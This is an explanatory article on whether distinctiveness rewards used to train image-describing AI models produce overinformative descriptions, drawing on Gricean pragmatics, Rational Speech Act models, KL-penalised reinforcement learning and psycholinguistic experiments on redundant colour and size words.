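# When rewarding distinctiveness makes AI outputs overinformative instead of helpful

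## What a distinctiveness reward is and why it might produce too much detail

A distinctiveness reward is a training signal for AI systems that describe things, most often images. The reward increases as the description makes it easier to pick the thing out of a set of alternatives. Such rewards might teach a model to say more than a helpful person would.

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) includes several descriptions of the same man in a photograph. A person wrote "pink shirt". Molmo, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and produces text), wrote "Man in pink shirt with short brown hair, looking left." After further training with a reward that depended on whether a second model located the man, Molmo wrote a full sentence that began "A man wearing a pink shirt and gray pants" and added that he was at the far right, with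 his left hand at his chin. If nobody else in the picture wears pink, "pink shirt" is enough to find him and the other details are unnecessary, though those two words would be almost useless to a reader who cannot see the picture.

### The reference game

The task behind this example is a reference game, in which a speaker describes an item and a listener tries to pick it out. The item is called the target, the other items a listener could mistake for it are the distractors, and together they form the contrast set. A phrase used to identify one object, such as "the small blue pin", is a referring expression. Researchers score the game by communicative success, the share of trials in which the listener picks the target. Either player can be a person or a model. The items can be objects within one picture, like the man in the pink shirt, or whole pictures, in which case the description is usually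 called a caption.

Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, give an example in which the target is a small black dog and the distractors are a large white dog and a small black cat. "The dog" fails because it fits two of the animals. "The black dog" works because "black" rules out the white dog and "dog" rules out the cat. "The small dog" works just as well, and so does "the small black dog", though it has one more adjective than necessary.

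In the formal version, a description singles out the target when everything in it is true of the target and, for each distractor, at least one thing in it is false. The listener must also know, or easily perceive, that the description fits only the target. For example, a passenger who tells a stranger on the bus to get off one stop before she does has identified exactly one stop, but the stranger still doesn't know where to get off.

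Researchers now give vision-language models the game as a written instruction. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompts the speaking model to describe one of several images so that a receiver can identify it, and sets a maximum number of words. The word limit is a separate rule that the goal of getting the image identified doesn't imply.

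### What a cooperative speaker does

The usual standard for how much a speaker should say comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) treats conversation as a joint effort with a purpose and sets out rules, called maxims, that people expect one another to follow. Under the two maxims about quantity, a speaker should be "as informative as is required" for the current purposes of the exchange, but should not be "more informative than is required." Grice compares this to helping someone repair a car. If they need four screws, a good helper hands over four, not two or six.

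"Cooperative" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In Grice's example, two mechanics share the immediate aim of repairing a car, even if one plans to drive off afterwards and leave the other stranded. A cooperative speaker gives the listener what the listener needs for their immediate shared purpose, and no more. That can include details that help the listener find the target faster, as well as details the listener needs to find it at all.

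Grice called the second maxim "disputable". Someone might object, he wrote, that too much information only wastes time and does not break any rule of cooperation. He answered that extra information can raise side issues and can mislead hearers, who may assume that the speaker had some reason for including it. He also suspected that a separate maxim, "Be relevant", already had the same effect.

Grice covers long-windedness under a separate maxim, "Be brief". His scheme therefore distinguishes giving too much information from using too many words, a distinction missing from much of the work on image descriptions.

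### How the reward works

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, use a distinctiveness reward in about its simplest form. They start from a captioner, a model that has already learned to write image captions by imitating human ones, and set it to play a reference game with a listener model. The captioner receives the target image and writes a caption. The listener model then scores every image in the contrast set against that caption, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that falls on the target. In symbols, let $s_0$ be the listener's score for how well the caption fits the target, and let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be its scores for the $n$ distractors. The reward is then

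$$R = \log \frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0} + e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

Each target sits among 99 distractors, which the researchers draw at random, so $n$ is 99.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of correct answers. The model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Training a captioner with a distinctiveness reward requires reinforcement learning because a caption is a series of separate word choices, so the training procedure cannot pass corrections from the listener's score directly back to the captioner.

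The listener in this set-up is CLIP, an image-text matching model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training takes a large batch of pairs and adjusts both networks so that the lists are similar for true pairs and dissimilar for all the mismatched ones. CLIP is a natural choice of listener because it was trained to work out which text belongs to which image out of thousands. It is still used as a source of reward for captioners, for instance among the rewards that *Re³Cap* (2026) compares.

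A reward can use CLIP without being a distinctiveness reward. Dessì and colleagues point out that some captioning systems use CLIP's similarity score between the caption and its own image as the reward, without any distractors. In a made-up example with three images, suppose a caption scores 3 against the target, 2 against a close distractor and 1 against a remote one. The target's probability is then about 0.67 and the distinctiveness reward is −0.41. If the captioner adds a detail that lowers the close distractor's score to 1 and leaves the target's at 3, the probability rises to about 0.79 and the reward to −0.24. A similarity reward would stay the same, because it depends only on the target's score.

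The reward is at most zero, which it would reach if all the probability fell on the target. Gains get smaller as the reward approaches that maximum. Raising the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 0.59 to the reward, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 0.10.

### Length, specificity, redundancy and overinformativeness

People who complain that a model "says too much" can mean several things, and a distinctiveness reward bears on each of them differently.

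Length is the number of words, and a caption can get longer without telling the reader anything new. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) have a model pad the caption "There are three girls playing a video game together" so that the girls "are engaged in the activity of playing a video game together".

Specificity is how many alternatives a description rules out. Another version of the caption in the same work describes the girls as young, sitting next to each other and "specifically using Nintendo Wii with wheels". That version is longer, but it also rules out many more pictures. A single extra word can make a description more specific, as when "red chair" becomes "small red chair".

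A detail is redundant if the listener does not need it to identify the target. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, give the example of a small blue pin shown with a big blue pin and a big red one. "The small pin" is enough to identify it, so "blue" is redundant in "the small blue pin", though it may still help the listener spot the pin.

An overinformative description contains more than the listener needs for the purpose at hand. Dale and Reiter imagine a room with one table in it and a host who says, "Sit by the brown wooden table." A guest might wonder why the colour and material matter, which is the kind of false lead Grice had in mind. If the host says "Sit by the newly painted table", the extra words don't help identify the table either, but the description is not overinformative because the host is using them to warn the guest not to touch it. Many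 psycholinguists use the term differently and call any redundant adjective overinformative, whether or not it helps the listener.

Specificity also depends on the contrast set. "The small blue pin" rules out no more than "the small pin" when the alternatives are the two other pins, but it rules out far more when they are a thousand photographs of assorted pins. The word "blue" can therefore be redundant for a listener at the table but valuable under a reward that scores the description against a large collection.

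### The suspicion

The formula above has no term for length, so extra words don't directly lower the reward, while any detail that fits the target better than it fits some distractor can raise it. In the system of Dessì and colleagues, a caption ends at the first full stop (or, for one of their captioners, at an end marker) and cannot exceed 40 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Within these limits, a caption of thirty words receives no length penalty compared with a caption of eight.

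A person has to read or hear every word, which takes time and attention. CLIP computes one score for the whole text, so it doesn't account for that effort.

The captioner also sees only the target image, so it can't tailor its words to the 99 distractors in the way that a person can say "pink shirt" after seeing that nobody else in the photograph wears pink. The safe policy is to mention whatever would distinguish the image from most others, and much of that detail will be redundant for any given set of distractors.

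The listener's scoring can also reward extra detail. CLIP's scores are graded, so some probability always stays with the distractors. Adding "blue" to "the small pin" can therefore still earn a little reward by lowering the red pin's score, even after the listener has in effect found the target. If the listener treated every word as simply true or false of an object, "the small pin" would already put all the probability on the target, and adding "blue" would gain nothing. Kapur and colleagues point out that, if nothing limited this, a maximally discriminative description could list every visible object and be accurate, specific and possibly unreadable.

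A distinctiveness reward is much more likely to encourage extra detail than padding. *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* gives an old rule of thumb for programs that generate such expressions: "Don't include elements that don't do anything". A distinctiveness reward only partly enforces this rule. Words that separate the target from distractors raise the reward, while words that do nothing have roughly no effect on it, so training has little reason to add or remove them. False details tend to lower the target's own score. The reward alone should therefore produce more specific descriptions, which will often be longer.

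### The reply

The main reply is that the listener may want the distinguishing detail. Grice's second maxim forbids more information than the purpose requires, and purposes vary. Dessì and colleagues draw on a distinction between captions that accompany a picture, as in a newspaper, and descriptions that replace it, as for a blind reader. A reader who can't see the picture may need to know about the hair, the trousers and the raised hand.

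Redundant words can help a listener even when the only goal is to identify the target. Dale and Reiter suggest that a speaker may say "the white bird" where "the bird" would do because colour is quicker to see than kind. Degen and colleagues go further and argue that leaving such a word out can mislead the listener or demand too much effort. They call such reference "usefully redundant" rather than "wastefully overinformative". On that view, the small extra reward for "blue" reflects a real chance that a listener will hesitate over what counts as small, so it is not a flaw in the formula.

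The reward's effect also depends on where the model starts. Captioners that learn by imitation tend to write vague captions, which is why Dessì and colleagues turned to a distinctiveness reward. Vague captions break Grice's first maxim, so adding detail brings them closer to what a cooperative speaker would say, at first, at least. But nothing in the formula marks the point where the reader has enough detail. That point depends on what the reader is trying to do and which alternatives the reader faces, and a listener model that scores a caption against 99 random photographs receives no information about either.

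## What formal models of communication predict

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model is a probabilistic account of how a speaker chooses words for a listener. Its formula is nearly the same as that of a distinctiveness reward, but it includes a penalty for the speaker's effort. Removing that penalty therefore shows what kind of speaker the reward favours.

### The model, step by step

The model starts with a literal listener, written $L_0$, who knows what words mean but does not ask why the speaker chose them. Every description $u$ fits every item $o$ to some degree $f(u,o)$. In the simplest version the fit is 1 if the description is true of the item and 0 if it is false. The listener divides each item's fit by the total:

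$$L_0(o \mid u) = \frac{f(u,o)}{\sum_{o'} f(u,o')}$$

If "blue" is true of two pins out of three, each of the two gets a probability of one half. (Some versions also weight each item by how strongly the listener expected it beforehand. The pin examples below assume a listener with no expectations.)

The speaker wants the listener to land on the target, $o^*$. The model gives each description a utility:

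$$U(u) = b_i \ln L_0(o^* \mid u) - b_c\, c(u)$$

The first part measures how well the description informs the listener. The logarithm is 0 when the listener is certain of the target and falls as the listener becomes less certain. In the second part, $c(u)$ is the utterance cost, meaning the effort of producing the description, often measured by its number of words. The weights $b_i$ and $b_c$ set how much each part matters to the speaker.

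The speaker then chooses each description with a probability proportional to $\exp(U(u))$. If $b_i$ is zero and words carry no penalty, the choice is random. As $b_i$ grows, the speaker chooses the most informative description more consistently. This version of the model comes from Degen and colleagues. In their example, a speaker wants the small blue pin from a set that also contains a big blue pin and a big red one, and may say only one word. "Small" identifies the pin, while "blue" leaves two candidates. With $b_i$ at 1 and no penalty on words, the speaker says "small" two-thirds of the time.

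The distinctiveness reward from the previous section is $\ln L_0$ with CLIP as the listener, which is the RSA utility with $b_i = 1$ and $b_c = 0$. In *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, White, Mu and Goodman (2020) train a speaker model on the RSA utility with a small penalty for length. Without that penalty, their training objective would be a distinctiveness reward.

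### True-or-false meanings

Consider first the case where words are either true or false of things, and the speaker can use two words, still with no penalty for length. With the same three pins, "small" and "small blue" both get the maximum reward, $\ln 1 = 0$. The model predicts "small" 40% of the time, "small blue" 40% and the ambiguous "blue" 20%.

So on this version of the theory, the reward gives a speaker no reason to add the extra word or to leave it out. Any penalty on words, even a slight one, makes "small" more likely. Mayn, Loy and Demberg, in *Modeling Overspecification as Uncertainty About Feature Uniqueness*, state the general result that if two descriptions are both unambiguous, the longer one is never more likely than the shorter, and the two are equally likely when there is no penalty. The longer one could be more likely only if its penalty were smaller, which Degen and colleagues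 think highly implausible.

Mayn and colleagues then show how an extra word can be useful without changing the word meanings in the model. They assume the speaker is unsure what else is in the scene. Someone who has not searched a crowded display cannot know that no other object shares the target's squiggly tail. The model represents this doubt by moving some probability to imagined competitors, which mix the target's features with those of the real distractors. Each added feature in a description rules out more of these competitors. Naming several features is then rational if checking that one of them is unique would take more effort than saying the others.

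A captioner that never sees the distractors is always in this position. Suppose that one contrast set in ten also contains a small pin of another colour. In those sets, "small" leaves the listener with two candidates and scores $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. Its average over all the sets is $-0.07$, compared with 0 for "small blue". Training would favour "small blue", although "blue" is redundant in nine sets out of ten.

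### Graded meanings

Degen and colleagues instead change the word meanings, using a continuous semantics in which a word fits an object to a degree between 0 and 1. They treat "small" as less dependable than "blue" because people can doubt whether a given pin counts as small.

The following illustration uses values from simulations by Degen and colleagues, who chose them because they best reproduced how often people in an earlier experiment used redundant words. A size word has a fit of 0.8 with objects it is true of and 0.2 with all others. For a colour word, these values are 0.99 and 0.01. The fit of a two-word phrase is the product of the fits of its words.

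| Phrase | Fit to small blue pin (target) | Fit to big blue pin | Fit to big red pin | Listener's probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "small" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.667 |
| "small blue" | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.798 |

"Small" alone now leaves a third of the probability on the wrong pins. Adding "blue" nearly rules out the big red pin and raises the logarithm by 0.18. The extra word is now rewarded, which it wasn't under true-or-false meanings, even though "small" still describes only one of the pins.

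In the reverse case, the small blue target appears with a small red pin and a big red one, so colour alone identifies it. The listener picks the target with probability 0.980 after hearing "blue" and 0.988 after hearing "small blue". The gain is only 0.007 because the colour word is already reliable and the size word is not. Degen and colleagues use this difference between the two cases to explain why people add unnecessary colour words much more often than unnecessary size words.

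With $b_i$ at 1, these gains are also the thresholds for how large a penalty on each extra word can be before the speaker should leave the word out. A speaker should add "blue" in the first scene if the penalty is below 0.18, and "small" in the second only if it is below 0.007. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, state the general rule that the speaker keeps adding descriptors while each one makes the message easier to recover by more than its penalty. In their illustrations, they set the penalty at 0.05 per descriptor. At that level, the speaker would say "small blue" in the first scene and "blue" in the second. A plain distinctiveness reward amounts to a penalty of zero, which leads the speaker to say "small blue" in both.

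Only the ratio of the two weights matters here. A speaker with $b_i$ at 30, as in several of Degen and colleagues' simulations, would tolerate a penalty thirty times higher.

For the same values, Degen and colleagues report a listener probability of 0.48 for "small" and 0.50 for "small blue". The equations above do not give those numbers, but exponentiating each fit value before dividing by the total reproduces them exactly. This change makes the gain smaller in the first scene and reverses the result in the second kind of scene, where they report 0.57 for the colour word alone and 0.52 for size and colour together, so adding the size word lowers the target's probability. Under the equations as written, a true word lowers that probability only if it fits some distractor better than it fits the target.

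The difference matters for rewards based on CLIP, whose scores also pass through an exponential. If those scores behave like logarithms of fit, extra true details never lower the reward. If they behave like the fit values themselves, a vague detail can dilute a precise one, so the reward weakly discourages adding details. The theory doesn't establish which case describes CLIP better.

Formal models of communication suggest that an AI speaker will overuse the details its listener recognises most reliably. White and colleagues found a case of this. Their speakers mentioned colour more often than shape, other things being equal. The researchers attribute this to the listener's neural network, which detects colours more accurately than shapes. People over-mention colour too, so the machine listener's strengths happened to match human habits here, but they may not for other kinds of detail.

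### How much one more word can earn

The pin calculations are instances of a single formula. Suppose the listener has already heard part of a description and gives distractor $i$ a probability of $p_i$. The next word fits that distractor with value $x_i$ and the target with value $x_0$. Dividing the listener's new probability for the target by the old one and taking the logarithm gives

$$\text{gain} = -\ln\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i \big(1 - \tfrac{x_i}{x_0}\big)\Big)$$

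The sum is the total probability that the word removes from the distractors. After "small", the big blue and big red pins each have a probability of one sixth. "Blue" removes none of the big blue pin's probability and 99% of the big red pin's, so the sum is 0.165 and the gain is 0.18, as before.

A word that fits every candidate equally well receives no reward, because $x_i = x_0$ for every $i$ and the sum is zero. For example, saying "pin" does not help the listener when everything on the table is a pin. A distinctiveness reward therefore encourages distinguishing detail but not padding.

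In theory, this protection can fail. Multiplying the fit values treats each word as independent evidence, an assumption Wu and Cai state for their own model. If "tiny" has the same fit values as "small", adding "tiny" to "small" raises the target's probability from 0.667 to 0.889, more than adding "blue" does, though a human listener would hear the same thing said twice. Experiments would have to show whether a trained listener model also assigns the target a higher probability when a distinguishing detail is repeated. If it does, the reward would encourage this form of padding.

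The second limit is that gains shrink as the listener becomes certain. The reward cannot rise above zero, so all further words together can add at most $-\ln L_0(o^* \mid u)$. This maximum is 0.41 after "small" in the first scene and only 0.02 after "blue" in the second. With any fixed penalty per word, the penalty eventually outweighs what the next word can add. Without one, a slightly longer description always scores higher, because a graded listener is never quite certain.

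The third limit concerns the contrast set, and it matters most for training. Suppose the first scene had 99 distractors, the number that Dessì and colleagues used, made up of one big blue pin and 98 big red ones. After the word "small", each red pin keeps a little probability, and together the red pins have most of it. "Small" now gives the target a probability of 0.039, while "small blue" gives it 0.668. The gain from adding "blue" rises from 0.18 in the original scene to 2.84.

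The word "small", nearly worthless in the second scene, becomes useful when the small blue pin is among 99 red ones, 50 small and 49 big. "Blue" alone gives the listener only a 0.50 probability of choosing the right pin, because slight doubts about each of the 99 red pins add up. "Small blue" raises this to 0.61. The gain in log probability (natural log) is 0.21, about 28 times the gain from adding "small" with two distractors. A listener who treated words as either true or false would have been certain after "blue" in both cases.

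The gain from saying "blue" depends on how many distractors the word helps to rule out, not simply on how many there are. If all 99 distractors were big blue pins, the gain would still be zero. In simulations by Degen and colleagues, the predicted use of redundant colour words likewise rises with the share of distractors that differ from the target in colour. The gain also rises when distractors are harder to tell apart from the target. If a small red pin replaces the big red one in the first scene, the gain from "blue" is 0.58, but the word is then no longer redundant, because the listener needs it.

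A captioner trained against 99 distractors can therefore learn a much higher value for "blue" than the word has for a reader with three pins on the table.

Extra words can also help when the listener is unreliable, up to a point. In Wu and Cai's model, the speaker holds a belief about how reliably a partner connects words with meanings. As that reliability falls, the best description at first gets longer, because each word leaves more doubt for the next one to remove. Then it collapses to the shortest one available, because another word would convey too little to outweigh the penalty the model puts on each word. Without that penalty, every extra descriptor still adds something, and the best length has no upper limit.

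### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

The calculations so far compare the rewards for different descriptions, but a trained model's output also depends on the training objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward alone has a degenerate solution, in which the model puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward. With a graded listener and no penalty for extra words, that text could be a caption that runs up to the length limit.

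The usual remedy is to add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the texts that the trained model produces, the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. It is zero if training changes nothing. Write $\pi$ for the trained model, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $t$ for the weight of the penalty. With a distinctiveness reward, training then tries to maximise

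$$J(\pi) = \sum_u \pi(u) \ln L_0(o^* \mid u) \;-\; t \sum_u \pi(u) \ln \frac{\pi(u)}{\pi_0(u)}$$

The two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -t \sum_u \pi(u) \ln \frac{\pi(u)}{\pi_0(u)\, L_0(o^* \mid u)^{1/t}}$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not add up to one over all texts. Dividing it by its total $Z$ fixes that and adds only the constant $t \ln Z$, which does not depend on $\pi$. What is left is $-t$ times a KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only if the two distributions are the same. So the best possible $\pi$ is

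$$\pi^*(u) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(u)\, L_0(o^* \mid u)^{1/t}$$

Korbak and colleagues give this result for any reward, replacing the listener term with $\exp(\text{reward}/t)$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the short proof.

This is an RSA speaker, whose probability of producing $u$ is proportional to $L_0^{b_i} \exp(-b_c\, c(u))$, with $b_i = 1/t$ and $b_c\, c(u) = -\ln \pi_0(u)$. Within RSA theory, *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) also establishes that a speaker who weights utterances by their prior probability is equivalent to one with an utterance cost.

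The ordinary RSA speaker also has a penalty of this kind. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, prove that RSA speakers maximise a mixture of expected utility and randomness, which is the objective above with a starting model that assigns all utterances equal probability. They also study a variant that weights each utterance by how often the speaker uses it overall. They warn against reading that weight as a fixed cost, since it changes as speaker and listener keep reasoning about each other. In penalised training, the weight is a fixed cost because the starting model stays frozen.

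The exponent can also affect outputs without training. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) has a language model propose clues in a guessing game, multiplies each clue's probability by the probability that a listener model would guess correctly from it, and samples from the result. This is the formula with $t = 1$, restricted to 32 candidate clues.

Penalised training thus does contain an utterance cost, but it depends on how likely the starting model was to produce a description, not on the number of words. The more likely the description, the smaller the penalty. Short descriptions therefore incur a small penalty if the starting model writes briefly. If it writes long sentences, a short phrase like "pink shirt" incurs a large penalty and a long sentence incurs a small one.

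Long outputs are not necessarily penalized heavily, even though a sentence's probability is a product over all its words and so is tiny for any particular long sentence. There are vastly more long sentences than short ones, and the penalty on length depends on the total share of the starting model's output that is long.

The pins example shows how the two forces combine. Suppose the only options are the sufficient phrase and the longer one with the redundant word. One starting model uses the longer phrase 10% of the time, and another uses it 90% of the time. The table gives the share of longer phrases at the optimum.

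| Scene | Starting model | $t = 1$ | $t = 0.1$ | $t = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "small" or "small blue" (gain 0.18) | brief (10%) | 12% | 40% | over 99% |
| "small" or "small blue" (gain 0.18) | wordy (90%) | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| "blue" or "small blue" (gain 0.007) | brief (10%) | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| "blue" or "small blue" (gain 0.007) | wordy (90%) | 90% | 91% | 93% |

If the extra word helps the listener appreciably and the penalty is weak, the reward can make even a model that started out brief add the word. When the word is nearly useless, the model keeps its starting habit at every penalty setting. A model that started out wordy therefore keeps adding the useless word, mostly because of that habit, not the reward.

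A reward that depends only on success or failure preserves those habits even more. Every successful description gets the same factor, $\exp(1/t)$ if success counts as 1, so the odds between a short success and a long one are the same as in the starting model. Wright and Suhr train under roughly these conditions in their outcome-only runs, with a penalty weight of 0.02, no deduction for length and a starting model that averages 15.4 words per description. The formula predicts little pressure towards brevity in those runs, but it describes the optimum, and a finite training run may stop well short of that.

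### What a word costs the listener

Everything above depends on a penalty per word that the theory does not specify. Degen and colleagues say they are agnostic about what goes into it. They set it to zero in one simulation and to 1 per word in another, and when they fitted the model to data from human speakers, the estimated weights on the penalty were close to zero.

*Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) instead penalizes the logarithm of a description's length, which restrains short descriptions more than long ones. Going from one word to two adds 0.69 to the penalty, while going from fifteen to sixteen adds 0.06. The model weights the listener term and the penalty equally, so a speaker would leave "blue" out of a two-word phrase, where it adds 0.18 to the listener term, but would add an equally informative word to a fifteen-word caption.

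Wu and Cai define an utterance's cost as the negative logarithm of its probability. This cost combines how easily the speaker produces the utterance with how customary it is with this partner. For example, "hi" is as easy to say as "good afternoon" but may be the wrong greeting for a senior colleague.

Most of these cost terms measure the speaker's effort. That is reasonable in a theory of how people talk, but it is a poor guide for a captioning system, which can produce an extra word with almost no computation while the user still has to read or hear it. A near-zero cost estimated from human speakers means that extra words take them little effort, but their listeners might still have preferred fewer.

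Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, measured some of the listener's side of communication. Their 114 participants watched the readings of four simulated drones while a voice assistant announced problems. One version of the assistant tracked what each participant knew from a briefing. It shortened a full alert, such as "drone 3, battery low", to "battery low" when it calculated that the participant could fill in the rest. Full alerts took an average of 2,845 milliseconds to speak, and short ones took 1,697.

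Participants responded correctly to 97.9% of the full alerts and 95.3% of the short ones. With short alerts, they reached the right reading about 520 milliseconds sooner measured from the start of the alert, but about 620 milliseconds later measured from its end, presumably because they had to work out the missing part. So leaving words out also burdens the listener, which a per-word penalty doesn't account for.

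These figures allow a rough comparison in the formula's own units. The full alerts' higher success rate is worth $\ln(0.979/0.953)$, or about 0.03, and it took listeners half a second more. A distinctiveness reward would prefer the full alert, since the half second counts for nothing. Someone with several drones to watch might well prefer the short one. (The comparison is generous to short alerts. The assistant used them where it expected the listener to cope, and a click on any of the problems that a short alert could refer to counted as correct.)

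The harm done by an extra word also depends on what else there is to say. A second version of the assistant had the same amount of speaking time but spelled out every problem in the order in which it arose. It ran out of time before the late problems appeared and announced none of the 332 that arose in the last steps. The version that adapted to the listener announced 83% of them. Das and colleagues caution that the two versions also differed in what they announced and when, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to shorter wording. Still, in that task, saying "drone 3" could use up time needed to warn the listener about drone 2, and a fixed penalty per word would not have reflected that.

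## Experiments on when people say more than necessary

People also use redundant words, so an unnecessary adjective in a model's description doesn't by itself distinguish the model from a cooperative speaker. Psycholinguists have measured this redundancy in people since at least the 1970s, mostly with reference games. They broadly agree on when speakers add words, but they agree much less on whether those words help the listener.

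*Rational over-specification in visually-situated comprehension and production* (Tourtouri, Delogu and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2006 estimate by Engelhardt and colleagues that speakers add unnecessary detail to 10% to 60% of their descriptions of an object when no other object of the same kind is in view. That range is too wide to serve as a baseline, so findings about what makes speakers add unnecessary detail more or less often are more useful.

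### Colour words and size words

The best-documented pattern is that speakers mention colour unnecessarily much more often than size. For example, if the target is a big green lightbulb and size alone identifies it, "the big lightbulb" is enough, but speakers add the colour in 75 to 80% of cases. When colour alone identifies it, they add the size in only 8 to 10%. In *Overinformativeness?*, Degen (2017) attributes these figures to experiments by Deutsch (1976), Pechmann (1989), Sedivy (2003), Gatt and colleagues (2011) and others. Degen and colleagues report that Van Gompel and colleagues found very similar rates in 2019, with 79% for redundant colour and 7% for redundant size.

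Degen and colleagues then ran their own version online with 58 pairs of people. Each pair saw the same three to five pictures, all of one kind of object, such as pins. A border marked the target on the speaker's screen only. The speaker could type anything into a chat box, and the listener clicked on a picture. The pictures appeared in a different order on each screen, so "the one on the left" was useless, and the instructions said so. Each pair played 72 rounds, of which 36 tested adjectives. Mentioning only size was enough to identify the target in 18 of those, and mentioning only colour was enough in the other 18.

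The researchers could classify 2,076 of the descriptions, and their regression put the odds of a redundant colour word at about 34 times the odds of a redundant size word. The predictions of the Rational Speech Act model with continuous semantics correlated with the observed shares of each type of description at 0.99 across conditions, and at 0.85 when the researchers also separated the individual objects. They fitted the model's five adjustable numbers to the same data, so the 0.99 shows that the model can reproduce this pattern, which is less impressive than forecasting it. The estimated fit values were 0.79 for size words and 0.88 for colour words. This gap is smaller than the one between 0.8 and 0.99 in the worked examples above, but it was still enough to reproduce the pattern because the fitted model gave heavy weight to informing the listener.

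These players typed, but people are probably no more redundant when they talk. A large experiment in *Factors causing overspecification in definite descriptions* (Koolen, Gatt and colleagues, 2011) found no difference in redundancy between spoken and written descriptions.

### The other objects in view

Speakers add more colour words when the scene is more varied. In *The effect of scene variation on the redundant use of color*, Koolen, Goudbeek and Krahmer (2013) had people describe pieces of furniture that differed from one another in few or many respects. Speakers never needed colour to identify the target, because the kind of furniture was enough in one experiment and kind and size were enough in another. Degen and colleagues quote the results twice with different numbers, but in both versions variety at least doubled the rate of redundant colour words. One version gives 27 to 28% for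 varied scenes and 4 to 10% for uniform ones. The other gives 24% and 18% for varied scenes, against 4% and 9% for uniform ones.

All of those rates are far below 75 to 80%, though colour was redundant in every case. Speakers therefore usually add colour when describing a small blue pin beside a big blue one, but not when describing a couch in a mixed set of furniture. One likely reason is that only the size word distinguishes the pin, while the noun "couch" already rules out most of the other furniture.

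Degen and colleagues varied the scene more finely, measuring the share of distractors that differed from the target in the redundant feature. In their regression, raising that share from zero to half multiplies the odds of a redundant colour word by about 18. It multiplies the odds of a redundant size word by about 6, from a much lower starting point. They believe they were the first to show the effect for size.

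The number of objects also affects how much people say. Rubio-Fernandez showed people displays of two, four and eight shapes in different colours. ILLC's *Too much information?* (2026), an article in a student magazine at the University of Amsterdam, reports that the more shapes there were, the more often people said "the blue star" where "the star" would do. People were much less likely to mention colour when the other shapes had the same colour as the target. In *How distractor objects trigger referential overspecification*, Koolen, Krahmer and Swerts found a similar increase when they added visual clutter to more realistic scenes.

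In *Contrast perception as a visual heuristic in the formulation of referential expressions*, Long, Moore and colleagues (2021) compared displays in several colours with displays in one. With the one-colour displays, speakers still said more than necessary, but they added some other property that did vary, so they don't simply have a fixed preference for colour words.

### Blue bananas and ordinary dogs

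Whether people say more than necessary also depends on how unusual an object's colour is for that object. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, showed Dutch students grids of six objects, mainly fruit and vegetables. The target was always the only object of its kind, so "the tomato" was enough to identify it. Another 40 people had already rated how typical each colour was of each object. Red tomatoes and yellow cheese were rated near the top, and red lettuce and a blue bell pepper at the bottom.

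Speakers mentioned an object's colour more often when it was less typical, with a correlation of −0.86 between typicality and the use of colour words across the 42 targets. Hardly anyone mentioned the colour of some ordinary objects, while nearly everyone mentioned it for some of the strange ones. The researchers also used a program to estimate, from the pixels alone, how much each object stood out, and the oddly coloured objects did not stand out more than the others. The effect therefore seems to come from what speakers know about the usual colours of things like tomatoes, rather than from how visually striking the objects are.

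In a second experiment, 31 speakers named the colour of 75.3% of atypically coloured targets and 14.3% of typically coloured ones. No speaker went against the trend, but only three named the colour of every atypical target and of no typical one. Everyone else was inconsistent to some degree, so a single person's description is a poor standard for judging a model's. The effect was a little weaker for objects with distinctive shapes, such as lobsters, which people recognise whatever their colour.

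Degen and colleagues tested the same idea with 61 pairs of participants and seven foods, each shown in a typical, a middling and an atypical colour. Other participants rated the yellow, brown and blue bananas 0.98, 0.66 and 0.42 as examples of "banana", on a scale from 0 to 1. In the regression, going from the yellow banana's rating to the blue one's multiplied the odds that a speaker mentioned the colour by about ten. The odds were also about twice as high when no other object on the screen shared the colour. The best version of the model needed no penalty on words, and its predictions for each object correlated with the results at 0.94.

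Speakers followed typicality even when it made them say too little. When a second banana was in view, they strictly needed to mention colour to identify the one they meant. Some still called the yellow one just "banana", presumably trusting the listener to pick the more typical one, but no speaker left out the colour of the blue one. Typicality can thus make human descriptions redundant in one round and technically ambiguous in the next.

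Long and colleagues found that speakers mentioned atypical colours only when the display contained some colour contrast. This fits the Dutch results, since every grid there contained three colours.

Nouns allow a cleaner test of specificity, because speakers can use a more specific noun without adding a word. The 58 pairs who described pins also described things like dalmatians. If another dog was present, the speaker needed "dalmatian". If the distractors were other animals, "dog" was enough, and if they were a shirt and a cookie, even "animal" was enough. People used the broadest term in under 2% of cases, so they were often more specific than necessary. But they mostly said "dog" rather than "dalmatian" unless another dog was present.

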